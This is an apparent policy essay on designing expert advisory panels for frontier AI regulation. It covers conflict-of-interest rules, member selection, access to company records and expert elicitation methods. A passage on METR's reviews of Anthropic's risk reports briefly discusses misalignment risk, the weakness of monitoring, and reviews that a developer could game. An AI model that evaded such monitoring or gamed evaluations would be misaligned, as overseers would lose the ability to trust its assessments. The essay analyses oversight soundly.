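Some of the most valuable influence may be over how a rule measures AI. In November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), they suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

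Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to each word that actually came next in a test passage. If the model gave one word a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. A model choosing blindly among four equally likely words would get the same score, so a lower perplexity means better prediction.

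Jared Kaplan of Anthropic responded four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a limit based on perplexity would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. Such training can make a model much better at writing software, for example, without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a developer could stay within the limit while its models became far more capable.

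If a panel had adopted perplexity on OpenAI's advice, it would have favoured any company whose progress came mostly from reinforcement learning. The exchange does not show that OpenAI intended this. Perplexity has obvious attractions as a single number that is easy to compute, and OpenAI proposed it in public, where a rival could object. Kaplan's reply is the kind of correction that Krishna and Morgan's model predicts when two well-informed experts have different biases.

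### Is there an industry interest to capture a panel for?

The leading companies often disagree. *MÖVE* (2026), a study that tests language models for the German public sector, notes that Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU code but Meta refused. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the successor to a bill that three of its largest competitors had opposed. Anyone who accuses "industry" of capturing a panel should therefore name the companies and the clause, because a change that helps one developer may hurt another.

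This rivalry gives a panel some protection, but only on questions that divide the companies. Developers disagree about rules that burden some of them more than others, such as a waiting period or a choice of metric, so a panel will hear good arguments from both sides. They tend to agree when a rule would burden them all about equally. Google and Microsoft compete fiercely, yet they used the same words to ask for lighter duties on discrimination. Participants in the drafting of the EU code said that the industry pushed back hardest on copyright, which affects every company that trains models on other people's work. xAI was willing to sign the code's chapter on safety and security but refused to sign the one on copyright.

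## How should members be chosen and their conflicts of interest handled?

When developers agree with each other, a government depends on the people it appoints to the panel. If it excludes everyone with industry ties, the panel may not know how current systems work, but including them may tilt the advice towards the companies.

### Four answers to the dilemma

One option is to appoint members with opposing interests and let them check each other. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* describes a commission on childhood vaccines for which US law requires this. Three of its nine appointed members are health professionals, and three come from the general public, including at least two legal representatives of children who suffered a vaccine-related injury or death. The other three are lawyers, including at least one who has represented injured people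 and one who has represented manufacturers. Krishna and Morgan's model favours this kind of arrangement when both sides know the facts, but critics of AI developers usually don't know them.

A government can instead appoint only people who have no stake in the outcome. The companies' opponents then find the report harder to dismiss, and no member has to leave the room when the panel discusses a particular company. But fewer people qualify, and the panel may have only second-hand knowledge of the newest models.

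A third approach is to let company staff give evidence and answer questions but not draft or vote. The panel gets much of their knowledge without giving them a say in the result. But staff can still choose what to tell the panel, so this does little to prevent information capture.

The remaining option is to build expertise inside government, so that officials can test a company's claim before a panel relies on it. Wei and colleagues recommend more money and talent for government bodies such as NIST. This takes years, and companies can influence government posts too. One of their interviewees said that some government roles lack public funding or depend on outside funding, and that companies can fill the gap. A former congressional staffer thought that extra technical staff in congressional offices sometimes made the most extreme forms of regulation less likely, which could reflect bias or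 better judgement.

A panel that assesses the risks of frontier AI should probably combine independent members who write and vote with company specialists who answer their questions and government staff who can check the answers. Representatives of opposing interests fit better in a separate stakeholder forum, where people are less likely to mistake a negotiated compromise for a scientific finding.

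### Balance in American law

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA) covers roughly 1,000 committees that advise the US government. It requires each committee to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the work it has to do. An agency that sets up a committee on its own authority must also write a balance plan explaining how it will look for candidates and which kinds of expertise or interest it wants.

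The Act doesn't specify which points of view count. Courts have either refused to judge a committee's balance or deferred heavily to the agency, according to *EPA Advisory Committees* (2019), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

A federal court was less deferential in March 2026, when it suspended the new appointments to the government's vaccine committee and the committee's votes. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had dismissed all 17 previous members and named the first replacements two days later. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee and Changes to Childhood* (2026) reports that the judge found only six of the 15 current members had any meaningful experience with vaccines. The judge reasoned that a committee of non-experts can't fairly represent the views within the relevant scientific community.

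That ruling was preliminary. By mid-August 2026 the appeal was ready for a decision, according to *Defendants Motion for Oral Arguments* (2026). If the reasoning is upheld on appeal, balance under FACA includes competence, and an agency that excluded nearly everyone who understands frontier models from an AI panel could face the same objection.

The ethics rules for a member of a FACA committee, such as PCAST, depend on whether the member counts as a special government employee or a representative. Special government employees work for the government for at most 130 days a year and have to disclose their finances. Agencies don't review representatives for conflicts of interest, because representatives are supposed to be biased.

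An agency can easily avoid an awkward review of an expert's conflicts of interest by calling the expert a representative. The US Office of Government Ethics noted in *DO-05-012* (2005) that some agencies had reclassified members from representatives to special government employees after it issued earlier guidance. An AI panel should therefore settle each member's status before appointment, and a representative shouldn't vote on what the science shows.

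### The European Commission's five types of member

The European Commission adopted general rules for its expert groups in 2016. They sort members into five types:

| Type | Who the member is | Whom the member speaks for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | An individual | Nobody; the member must act independently and in the public interest |
| B | An individual | An interest that several organisations share, but no single organisation |
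| C | An organisation, such as a company, union, university or campaign group | Itself |
| D | A national authority | An EU member state |
| E | Another public body | Itself |

Type A members have to declare their interests. Members of types B and C have to join the EU's register of lobbyists instead. An engineer at an AI company could in principle fit any of these three types, so the type they are assigned determines which rule they must follow.

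Emily O'Reilly, then the European Ombudsman, began an inquiry into the European Commission's expert groups in 2014. She wanted a binding requirement of balance, an open call for applications for every group, and fuller minutes. She also asked the Commission to check the background of everyone applying in a personal capacity. If it found a conflict of interest, it could still consider that person as a representative, but shouldn't present them as independent. The Commission's 2016 rules met several of these requests. When O'Reilly closed the inquiry in 2017, she was still pressing for more informative minutes.

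### Specialists who inform but don't vote

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, brings together working groups of scientists to judge whether a substance or activity causes cancer. Some of the people who know most about a chemical work for its maker, and IARC can bring them in as "invited specialists" if it needs their knowledge.

Under IARC's published rules, invited specialists can join the discussions, but they can't chair a meeting, draft text that describes or interprets the cancer data, or take part in the final evaluation. About two months before a meeting, IARC publishes the participants' names and a summary of their interests, so outsiders have time to point out anything missing.

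IARC applies the rule to ties on any side. When a group assessed the weedkiller glyphosate in 2015, its invited specialist was Christopher Portier, a retired US government scientist who drew a part-time salary from an environmental advocacy group. An invited specialist can't vote but can still influence the members who do, and critics of the group's conclusion that glyphosate probably causes cancer complained about Portier's presence.

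An AI panel that copied this arrangement would have to decide which text is equivalent to cancer data. For example, it could let a developer's staff draft the description of how companies test their models, but allow only members to write the passage on whether those tests are good enough.

### How a conflict rule changed the balance of a panel

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) funds university research on pollution, and for decades it appointed some of the scientists it funded to its advisory committees. On 31 October 2017 its administrator, Scott Pruitt, issued a directive that barred EPA grant holders from those committees. The directive exempted state, tribal and local government bodies.

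One argument for the ban was that scientists who depend on an agency's money may hesitate to contradict it and may have to review their own work. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *EPA Administrator Pruitt Cleans Up Advisory Committees* cites a Senate committee's finding that six of the seven members of the 2015 clean air committee had received a total of $119 million in EPA research grants. The institute is an advocacy group that supported the directive.

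But the directive didn't bar scientists with private funding, as Courthouse News reports. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which sued, alleged that it disqualified some 8,000 leading academic and non-profit researchers. One air pollution researcher, Elizabeth Anne Sheppard, gave up her share of a $3 million grant to stay on a committee. The people most likely to hold a grant were also among the best qualified. Harvard Law School's *Courts Strike Down EPA Advisory Committee Directive* (2020) argues that competition for EPA grants is so stiff that the winners are likely to lead their fields. (Its legal clinic had filed briefs against the directive.)

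The two main science boards soon looked quite different:

| | January 2017 | March 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Science Advisory Board, academics | 36 of 47 (77%) | 22 of 44 (50%) |
| Board of Scientific Counselors, academics | 11 of 17 (65%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| Board of Scientific Counselors, industry | 1 | 3 |
| Board of Scientific Counselors, government | 3 | 6 |

These figures are from GAO. After the previous change of president, in 2009, the share of academics on both boards barely changed. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Removing Academic Scientists from Science Advisory Panels* reports that the Union of Concerned Scientists counted the Science Advisory Board slightly differently and found that the share of industry scientists rose from 6% to 22%.

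The ban can't explain all of this. The same directive instructed officials to rotate members more often and to spread seats across the country, and the share of Science Advisory Board members from the South rose from 28% to 52%. Five members of the Board of Scientific Counselors had already served six years and couldn't continue. The EPA also told GAO that it had deliberately cut the academics' share of the Science Advisory Board because 77% was too much for one "stakeholder group". That reasoning defines balance by type of employer and treats professors as another interested party. The judge in the vaccine case, by contrast, understood balance as a spread of views among people who know the subject.

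Three groups of plaintiffs challenged the directive. Two trial courts sided with the EPA, but appeals courts later revived both cases. In the third case, in New York, Judge Denise Cote (2020) struck down the ban on grant holders in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S Environmental Protection Agency et al*, because the EPA had given no reason for abandoning its longstanding practice and its records contained no evidence that grants had biased anyone's advice. Six days later, three D.C. Circuit judges also ruled against the agency in *Physicians for Soc.Responsibility v. Wheeler* (2020). The EPA had previously concluded that grant holders could give unbiased advice on matters unrelated to their grants, and it hadn't explained why it no longer thought so, according to Justia's summary, *Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Wheeler* (2020). The judges rejected the argument that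 the ban was illegal merely because it was stricter than the government's standard ethics rules.

So the courts left room for a similar ban with a better justification. In June 2020 the EPA (2020) announced that it wouldn't appeal the plaintiffs' win, and that any future blanket ban should take the form of an ethics regulation approved by the Office of Government Ethics. It added that the ruling did not affect current membership. The scientists who had left did not get their seats back.

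Later administrations changed the boards without a conflict rule, by dismissing their members. The Biden administration dismissed every member of the Science Advisory Board and the clean air committee in 2021 (American Thoracic Society, *EPA Dismisses Trump Appointed Members From EPA Panels*, 2021), and the second Trump administration did the same in January 2025 (The Hill, *EPA dismisses clean air, science advisory boards*). The new Science Advisory Board of April 2026 includes two employees of the chemical manufacturer Chemours and a climate science sceptic (Guillén, *Zeldin rebuilds Science Advisory Board*, 2026). Whoever appoints the members of a US committee can normally dismiss them at will. A law that created an AI panel could instead give its members fixed terms and let the government remove them only for misconduct.

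A government could easily write an AI version of the directive by barring anyone who holds one of its AI safety research grants and calling this an independence rule. Many of the remaining scientists would be paid by companies.

### Filling 15 seats from 60 candidates

Suppose a government wants a panel of 15, close to the median of 16 for US advisory committees. It has 60 qualified candidates, and 40 of them have industry ties. Eighteen of the 40 work for an AI developer or own shares in one. The other 22 have weaker ties, such as a research grant or a job that ended more than a year ago. The government would like three people from each of five fields.

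A strict rule bars anyone with an industry tie from serving. A mixed rule bars the 18 but allows up to five of the 22 to serve.

| Field | Candidates with ties | Candidates without ties | Panel under the strict rule | Panel under the mixed rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Building frontier models | 15 | 1 | 1 | 3 (2 with ties) |
| Testing models for dangerous abilities | 11 | 1 | 1 | 3 (2 with ties) |
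| Cybersecurity | 8 | 2 | 2 | 3 (1 with ties) |
| Economics and trade | 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Law and regulation | 2 | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 40 | 20 | 15 | 15 (5 with ties) |

The strict rule produces a panel with 11 lawyers and economists and four technical experts. It would be good at spotting loopholes in a draft law and estimating what a rule would cost. But only one member would be an expert on building models, so the panel would lose that expertise if that person fell ill. The government also has little choice of members, since it has to take 15 of the 20 eligible people. If one foundation funds 12 of those 20, at least seven panel members will depend on the same donor, even though none has an industry tie.

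Under the mixed rule, the panel gains five technical experts and loses two economists and three lawyers. If the five members with ties voted together, they would need only three of the other ten to win. But they could agree because they know the technology, so a shared vote wouldn't prove bias.

Recusal can undo the mixed rule's gain in technical expertise. If the panel discusses a rule for all developers and the five members with weak ties have to withdraw, the remaining ten include only the same four technical experts as under the strict rule. A government that adopts the mixed rule therefore has to let the five vote on industry-wide questions. Otherwise it would do better to appoint the strict panel and invite them as specialists.

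Neither panel includes any of the 18 people with the strongest ties, who probably know the most about unreleased models. Both panels would have to hear from some of them as witnesses.

### What an AI disclosure form should ask

Forms designed for drug or pollution panels ask about jobs, investments and grants. An AI panel needs a longer list:

| Interest | What members should declare |
| --- | --- |
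| Salary and fees | Employers, consulting clients and paid talks over the past five years, for the member and their partner |
| Equity and options | The number of shares or options in each company, the price at which the member can buy, and when they can sell |
| Research grants | Company money for the member or their laboratory, its share of the laboratory's budget, and any right of the company to review results |
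| Computing credits and model access | The market value of free computing, any early access to unreleased models, and whether the company can withdraw either |
| Confidentiality and non-disparagement terms | Which companies the terms protect, which subjects they cover, and what the member would lose by breaking them |
| Job talks | Current offers, applications and informal approaches, including those the member has made |
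| Advocacy and philanthropy | Funding from groups on any side, such as AI safety foundations, civil rights groups and industry-backed institutes, and any AI shares those funders are known to hold |

A former employee who has signed a non-disparagement agreement may look independent but be unable to criticise the company. OpenAI used such agreements for departing staff until 2024, and linked them to the staff's shares. A member bound by a confidentiality agreement may also know that a company's evidence is incomplete but be unable to tell the panel. Before appointing someone bound by either kind of agreement, the government could ask the company to release them from it for the panel's work.

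Computing credits are easy to miss as a conflict of interest because no money changes hands. A laboratory that gets $500,000 worth of free computing from a company could be more dependent on it than one that gets a $100,000 cash grant, especially if the laboratory can't do its research on any other machines.

Financial disclosure forms are useful only if someone checks them. GAO found that 17 of the 74 forms it examined from EPA committee members lacked an ethics official's signature confirming that the member complied with the rules. At times in 2017, the EPA's ethics office had fewer than three full-time posts. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that ethics offices often lack knowledge of the AI industry and the variety of jobs in it. Such an office might not realise that a "research fellow" had been testing a developer's models under contract. Publishing the declarations, as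 the EU does for its scientific panel on AI, lets rivals and journalists check them too.

### Thresholds, recusal and waivers

Rules on conflicts of interest usually ignore small stakes. US law lets the ethics office exempt interests that are "too remote or too inconsequential" to affect a person's work. A dollar threshold works reasonably well for shares in a listed company, but badly for options in a start-up. Suppose a member has options to buy 10,000 shares at $50 each, the current price. Using them today would bring no profit, but if the shares rise to $150, the options will bring $1 million. For an AI panel, it would be safer to treat any equity in a developer as a reason not to vote, and to let people sell before they join.

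A grant's share of a laboratory's budget is more informative than its dollar amount. A grant of $100,000 is 2% of the budget of a laboratory that spends $5 million a year, but half the budget of one that spends $200,000.

Recusal suits questions about a single company, such as whether its new model needs more testing. It should cover drafting and discussion as well as the vote. It works badly for general questions, as the 15-seat panel showed. If a candidate would have to withdraw from most of the agenda, the government should make them a witness rather than a member.

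US law lets officials grant a conflict-of-interest waiver to a special government employee on an advisory committee if the need for the person's services outweighs the potential conflict. The test is sensible, but the official who applies it has often already decided whom they want. A government could require the official to publish the waiver before the first meeting and explain why the person couldn't contribute as a non-voting specialist.

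### Cooling-off periods and pay

A cooling-off period bars people from joining a panel until some time after they leave a company. This weakens loyalties, but in AI it also makes their knowledge out of date. Someone who left a developer two years ago may never have worked with the kind of system the panel is assessing. A wait of six to twelve months, for people who no longer hold equity in the company, would probably lose less knowledge than a longer one, though nobody has tested this.

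A cooling-off period addresses a different problem, the payments that many drug advisers received after their service. Wei and colleagues recommend stricter limits on jobs after government service, but warn that governments also need people who know the industry. Full-time officials might accept a two-year ban on working for developers, but unpaid advisers who give up ten days a year probably won't, and the best candidates have the most to lose. A shorter ban, combined with a duty to report any new job or contract for several years, would be easier to accept.

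Pay affects who can afford to serve. FACA allows agencies to pay committee members but doesn't require it, and some statutes specify that members serve without pay. A company can let a senior employee spend 40 days on a panel while still paying their salary. Small charities and self-employed researchers often can't afford to give that much time, so an unpaid panel tends to favour candidates with rich employers. The general ceiling on committee pay in the United States was $191,900 a year in 2024, or roughly $740 per working day. At that rate, 40 days would cost about $30,000 per member, or $450,000 for a panel of 15. That total is small compared with the damage bad advice on frontier AI could do, but the daily rate is far below what a leading AI researcher can earn at a company.

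### Who chooses the members and the chair

All these rules leave a lot of discretion to whoever appoints the members. One way to limit it is to separate nomination from selection. Under the US pesticide law, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation each nominate six people for a scientific panel, and the EPA's administrator picks seven of the 12. The two science agencies decide who is qualified, and the administrator can't add anyone to the list. For an AI panel, national academies could make the nominations. They could perhaps find names through co-nomination, as long as the first people they ask aren't all from the same circle.

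The appointing official should also have to give reasons for each appointment. EPA staff normally write down why they recommend each candidate, but GAO found no such record for 20 people who joined two of the agency's science committees in the 2018 fiscal year. Without that record, outsiders can't tell whether the administrator overruled the staff. GAO recommended that the EPA follow this step, but the agency disagreed.

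FACA doesn't specify how a committee gets its chair. In some cases a statute lets the president or an agency head choose, and the EU's scientific panel on AI recommends its own. Election by the members makes the chair less dependent on the minister, but it gives the majority control of the agenda as well as the votes. Appointment by the minister weakens the majority's hold on the agenda but makes the chair more dependent on the minister. Whoever chooses, the chair of a panel on frontier AI should have no financial tie to a developer, because a chair who steps aside from one item has to hand over the running of the meeting. The chair also shouldn't pick the other members, as the business people who led the Dutch energy platforms did.

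## How should a panel be run so that it weighs safety against competitiveness?

Even well-chosen members can give misleading advice if their mandate mixes questions of safety and competitiveness. In 1988 the British government asked four scientists, led by the Oxford zoologist Richard Southwood, to advise on BSE, a new brain disease in cattle. The Ministry of Agriculture, which helped to set up the group, was responsible for both food safety and the farming industry. The four reported in February 1989 that BSE was "most unlikely" to affect human health, but warned that the implications would be extremely serious if they were wrong. Ministers repeated the reassurance for years and seldom mentioned the warning. In 1996 they had to announce that BSE had probably spread to people. The human form of the disease has killed nearly 180 people in Britain.

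Patrick van Zwanenberg and Erik Millstone, in their chapter of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001), explain why Southwood's working party on BSE didn't propose banning cattle brains from all food. Southwood later called such a ban a "no-goer", since the ministry already thought the group's proposals revolutionary. The group's advice therefore combined an estimate of the danger with a guess about what a ministry would accept, and readers couldn't separate the two.

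### One panel or two?

The US National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, dealt with this problem in *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983). It distinguished risk assessment, which means estimating what harm a substance can do, how likely the harm is and how many people face it, from risk management, which means deciding what to do about it given the costs, the available technology and the politics. The Council wanted agencies to keep the two clearly separate in writing, so that nobody could adjust an estimate to suit a decision. But it advised against moving the assessors into a separate organisation, as a chemical industry group had proposed, partly because they would lose touch with the decisions their work was meant to inform.

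The same report contains the best-known objection to its distinction. Toxicologists rarely have data on people exposed to low doses, so they have to make assumptions, for example about whether benign tumours in rats count as a warning of cancer. The Council listed about 50 points where an assessor has to make such a choice. Science doesn't settle these choices, and a cautious assumption can raise the estimated risk many times over.

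AI assessors have to make similar choices. If a model fails at a dangerous task after testers have worked with it for a day, the assessors can conclude that it lacks the ability, or assume that a determined attacker would get further in a month. Their choice depends partly on which mistake they would rather make. A panel can't avoid such judgements, but it can list them and show how the result changes under a different assumption. A minister can then see whether a reassuring estimate depends on one optimistic guess.

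A government could still give both questions to one panel. One advantage is that members who know a safety test takes 30 days and delays a launch may find a way to do it in 10. But members may also soften a finding about risk in return for a concession on costs, and the final text wouldn't show the bargain.

With separate panels, independent members can estimate the risk without considering companies' market share. Company representatives can sit on the economic panel, where their knowledge of costs and foreign rivals is most useful and their bias is easier to allow for. But each panel may exaggerate the importance of its own subject, or study policies that the other has ignored.

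For frontier AI, two panels working from one list of options seem the better choice. Both would score every option, then meet to look for less burdensome ways of getting the same protection. The list should include doing nothing, as well as measures that developers may dislike, such as limits on use or slower development. Outsiders should be able to add options, and the panels should have to explain why they dropped any. The mandate should also treat competitiveness as something to investigate, so that the panels ask how much of their lead domestic developers would lose, and for how long, rather than how to protect that lead.

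### Staff, money and company records

Each of the two panels needs its own set of papers. The staff who write them should answer to the chairs, who should hire them and assess their work. A government can borrow engineers from developers to explain a system, but shouldn't let them summarise the evidence on it. A panel also needs money that the ministry can't cut partway through its work, so that it can commission its own tests. Otherwise it has to rely on whichever tests the developers chose to run.

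Besides money, a panel needs access to a developer's internal records, which can change its conclusions. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers didn't intend). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read the internal version of the report and assessed this argument for METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

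A panel that saw only the public version would probably have reached the same overall verdict but given monitoring too much credit for it. That mistake would become more serious as the models improved, because safety would then depend more on monitoring.

Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted this review. Jurkovic and colleagues report that it made no redactions and that none of their conclusions changed. But a company that can block a report may affect what reviewers choose to write. Akinai (2026) writes in a Japanese news report that, under a newer arrangement, six METR staff have nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, and the company has no veto over their risk analysis.

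Even with better access, reviewers may be unable to show others what they found. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it was trying to remove information that could speed up other developers.

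Anthropic was also less certain in the private version of its August report than in the public one. In public, it wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic privately called it plausible that the research was more than twice as fast, and that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's main indicators. METR's reviewers agreed in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

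A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the unredacted assessment in November 2026. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day under the same title and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He wrote that the refusal reinforced concerns that developers were putting competition with each other above public safety.

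Anthropic's reason may also be about safety, since publishing methods that speed up AI research would help every developer go faster. But that is an argument for giving a panel confidential access to the evidence, not for withholding it entirely. A few members and staff could read the records on secure premises, and the panel could publish its conclusions and mark the ones that depend on secret evidence. METR already does something similar by disclosing whether redacted material was important to its findings.

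A panel also needs a way to check what it is told. In a 2025 review of Anthropic, METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts, so its reviewers could see what had been removed. They also received written and spoken answers to their questions, but had to take many of those answers on trust, and they didn't think their methods would withstand a developer that tried to game the review. It would help to give panels access to original logs, let them interview engineers privately, and protect employees who correct their employer's account.

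All this access was voluntary, so a developer can withdraw it. A law could give a panel the right to see records without giving it any power to make rules. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, can subpoena evidence, for example, but can only recommend changes. The manufacturer's engineers help it establish the facts, and the Board's staff then analyse the cause without them.

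### Private estimates before discussion

Once the panel has heard the evidence, each member should write down an estimate before hearing anyone else's. In an experiment by Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011), 144 students estimated figures such as Switzerland's population density. Students who saw other people's answers gave more similar estimates and became more confident, but their collective accuracy didn't improve. A minister who sees 15 similar estimates may think that 15 people reached the figure independently when most of them adjusted theirs to the first one they heard.

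Discussion is still useful, because members know different things. In the Delphi surveys that Britain's foresight panels used, people revise their estimates after seeing everyone's answers. Havas and Weber add that, ideally, people who disagree with an emerging consensus should have to explain why. In Gene Rowe and George Wright's 1999 review of experiments on the method, Delphi groups did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one and about the same in two. They also did better than a simple average of first estimates in 12 studies, worse in two and tied in two. Many of these studies used students and questions with known answers, so the results may not hold for experts judging a new technology.

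A panel should also ask members in advance for facts they think the others lack. Groups tend to spend their time on what everybody already knows. Li Lu and colleagues (2012) combined 65 studies in which the facts pointed to one best choice. Groups were eight times less likely to find it when each member held only some of the important facts than when everybody had all of them. An engineer who knows of an alarming test result may never mention it if the conversation stays on published benchmarks.

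### Weighting experts by their accuracy

Some members will be better than others at judging what they don't know. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to measure this, and volcanologists have used it to advise the authorities on the Caribbean island of Montserrat. Each expert first answers calibration questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For an AI panel, these could be about test results that developers haven't yet published.

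For each question, the expert gives three figures that they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true value fall below the lowest figure, nine in each of the two middle ranges, and one above the highest. The table compares two invented experts with that ideal.

| Where the true answers fell | Ideal | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
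| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below the 5% figure | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Between the 5% and 50% figures | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Between the 50% and 95% figures | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Above the 95% figure | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Calibration score | 1 | 0.62 | 0.00014 |

The calibration score is roughly the chance that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by bad luck. Expert 2 was far too confident, since half the answers fell outside ranges that should have contained nine in ten of them.

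Experts could get a good calibration score by giving uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke multiplies that score by a second one that rewards narrow ranges. Even if Expert 2 scored three times as high as Expert 1 on the second score, Expert 1's estimates would get about 1,500 times as much weight. Expert 2 would still take part in the discussion but would have almost no effect on the final answer.

Abigail Colson and Cooke (2017) tested the method on 33 studies, using some of the calibration questions to set the weights and the rest to check them. Weighting by performance beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 on a measure that combined calibration with how narrow the ranges were. Most of the advantage came from narrower ranges, and equal weighting was better calibrated on the questions used for checking. Cooke was assessing his own method, and the statistician Robert Clemen had earlier found that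 it had a much smaller advantage over equal weighting.

The method detects overconfidence better than dishonesty. A member who wants weak rules could answer every calibration question honestly, earn a high weight, and then skew the one estimate that matters. Company staff may also score well because they have seen similar test results, but that doesn't make them good judges of a rare catastrophe. A panel could reasonably publish the weighted result beside the unweighted median and explain any large gap between them.

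### Critics and minority reports

Assigning someone to argue against the emerging view gives a panel some protection against agreeing too quickly. David Schweiger and colleagues (1986) compared groups that worked by consensus with groups that had an assigned critic. The groups with critics made better recommendations, but the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more willing to work together again.

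A critic who really disagrees may be more useful than one assigned to the role. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) found that people thought of more original solutions when they faced an authentic dissenter than when they faced someone playing the part. The role-played critic sometimes led group members to think up more support for their original opinion. An AI panel should therefore invite someone who believes the opposing case, and assign the role only if nobody does. The critic also needs access to the same records as everybody else.

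If members still disagree after discussion, the panel should publish the disagreement, because forced consensus would hide it from ministers. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the commission that investigated the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with working engineers giving the higher risks and managers the lower ones. Feynman threatened to take his name off the report unless it included his observations, and they appeared as an appendix. Two of the shuttles' 135 missions ended in disaster, a rate close to the engineers' estimates.

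One famous dissenter who was right doesn't show that dissenters usually are. Some more systematic evidence comes from the Bank of England, whose interest-rate committee publishes how each member voted. Petra Gerlach-Kristen (2004) found that disagreement in these votes helped predict later rate changes, so the published minority votes contained information that the decision alone didn't.

Companies can also use minority reports. A member who shares a developer's interests and loses the argument could write a dissent to give the minister an excuse for ignoring the majority. The panel can reduce this risk by capping the length of dissents, attaching the dissenter's declaration of interests, and asking both sides to name the evidence that would change their minds. It shouldn't forbid dissents, since the developer's case may be correct.

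### A worked trade-off

Suppose the two panels have scored two ways of regulating the release of new frontier models, on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Under option A, independent testers must approve each model. Under option B, developers do their own tests and publish the results. A gets 0.9 for safety and 0.4 for competitiveness, while B gets 0.6 and 0.8.

The usual way to combine such scores is a weighted average. If safety gets a weight of w and competitiveness gets the rest, option A's total is 0.9w + 0.4(1 − w), or 0.4 + 0.5w. Option B's is 0.6w + 0.8(1 − w), or 0.8 − 0.2w. The two are equal when 0.7w = 0.4, or w is about 0.57, so option A wins only if safety has more than about 57% of the weight.

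| Weight on safety | Option A | Option B | Better option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.72 | B |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 | B |
| 57% | 0.69 | 0.69 | Tie |
| 70% | 0.75 | 0.66 | A |

A lobbyist who can't change the weights can try to change the scores. If a developer persuaded the risk panel to raise B's safety score from 0.6 to 0.7, A would need over two-thirds of the weight on safety to win. Suppose instead that the economic panel redefined 0 and 1 so that its scale covered twice the range of outcomes. The gap between A and B in competitiveness would shrink from 0.4 to 0.2, and A would win with anything over 40% of the weight on safety, although neither policy had changed. A weight means little until the panel has said what 0 and 1 stand for on each scale. They might stand for the worst and best options on the list, each described in terms of likely accidents or lost sales.

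### A safety floor

An alternative is to set a minimum level of safety that no economic gain can offset. With a minimum of 0.7, option B would fail, however much it helped domestic companies.

A minimum safety standard suits harms that nobody could reverse or compensate for. Under a weighted average, a large enough profit can offset any loss of safety, even if the profit goes to shareholders while everyone else bears the risk. A minimum standard is also harder to lobby against with optimistic sales forecasts, because no forecast can make an option that falls below it acceptable.

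A safety floor can give absurd results near the line. If the floor were 0.70, an option scoring 0.69 for safety and 1.0 for competitiveness would lose to one scoring 0.70 and 0.1. Companies would also focus their lobbying on where the floor is set and whether an option meets it. And if a strict floor at home let a foreign developer with worse safeguards take the lead, people might end up less safe. The risk panel would have to include that effect in its safety scores, which would bring part of the competitiveness argument into the safety assessment.

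American food law shows how a rigid safety floor can fail. The Delaney clause of 1958 banned any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose or the benefit. As chemists learned to detect smaller traces, the rule began to cover tiny risks. Congress blocked a ban on the sweetener saccharin in 1977, and in 1996 it exempted pesticide residues from the clause.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive sets limits on risk and weighs safety against cost below them. It normally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, as intolerable whatever the benefits. Below those limits, companies must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they were worth. This is probably the best model for frontier AI too, although nobody can yet calculate the yearly risk from an AI system as engineers can for a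 chemical plant. A limit for AI would have to be something people can check, such as a requirement that independent testers fail to get past a model's safeguards, and the panel would have to revise it as testing improved.

### Who chooses the weights

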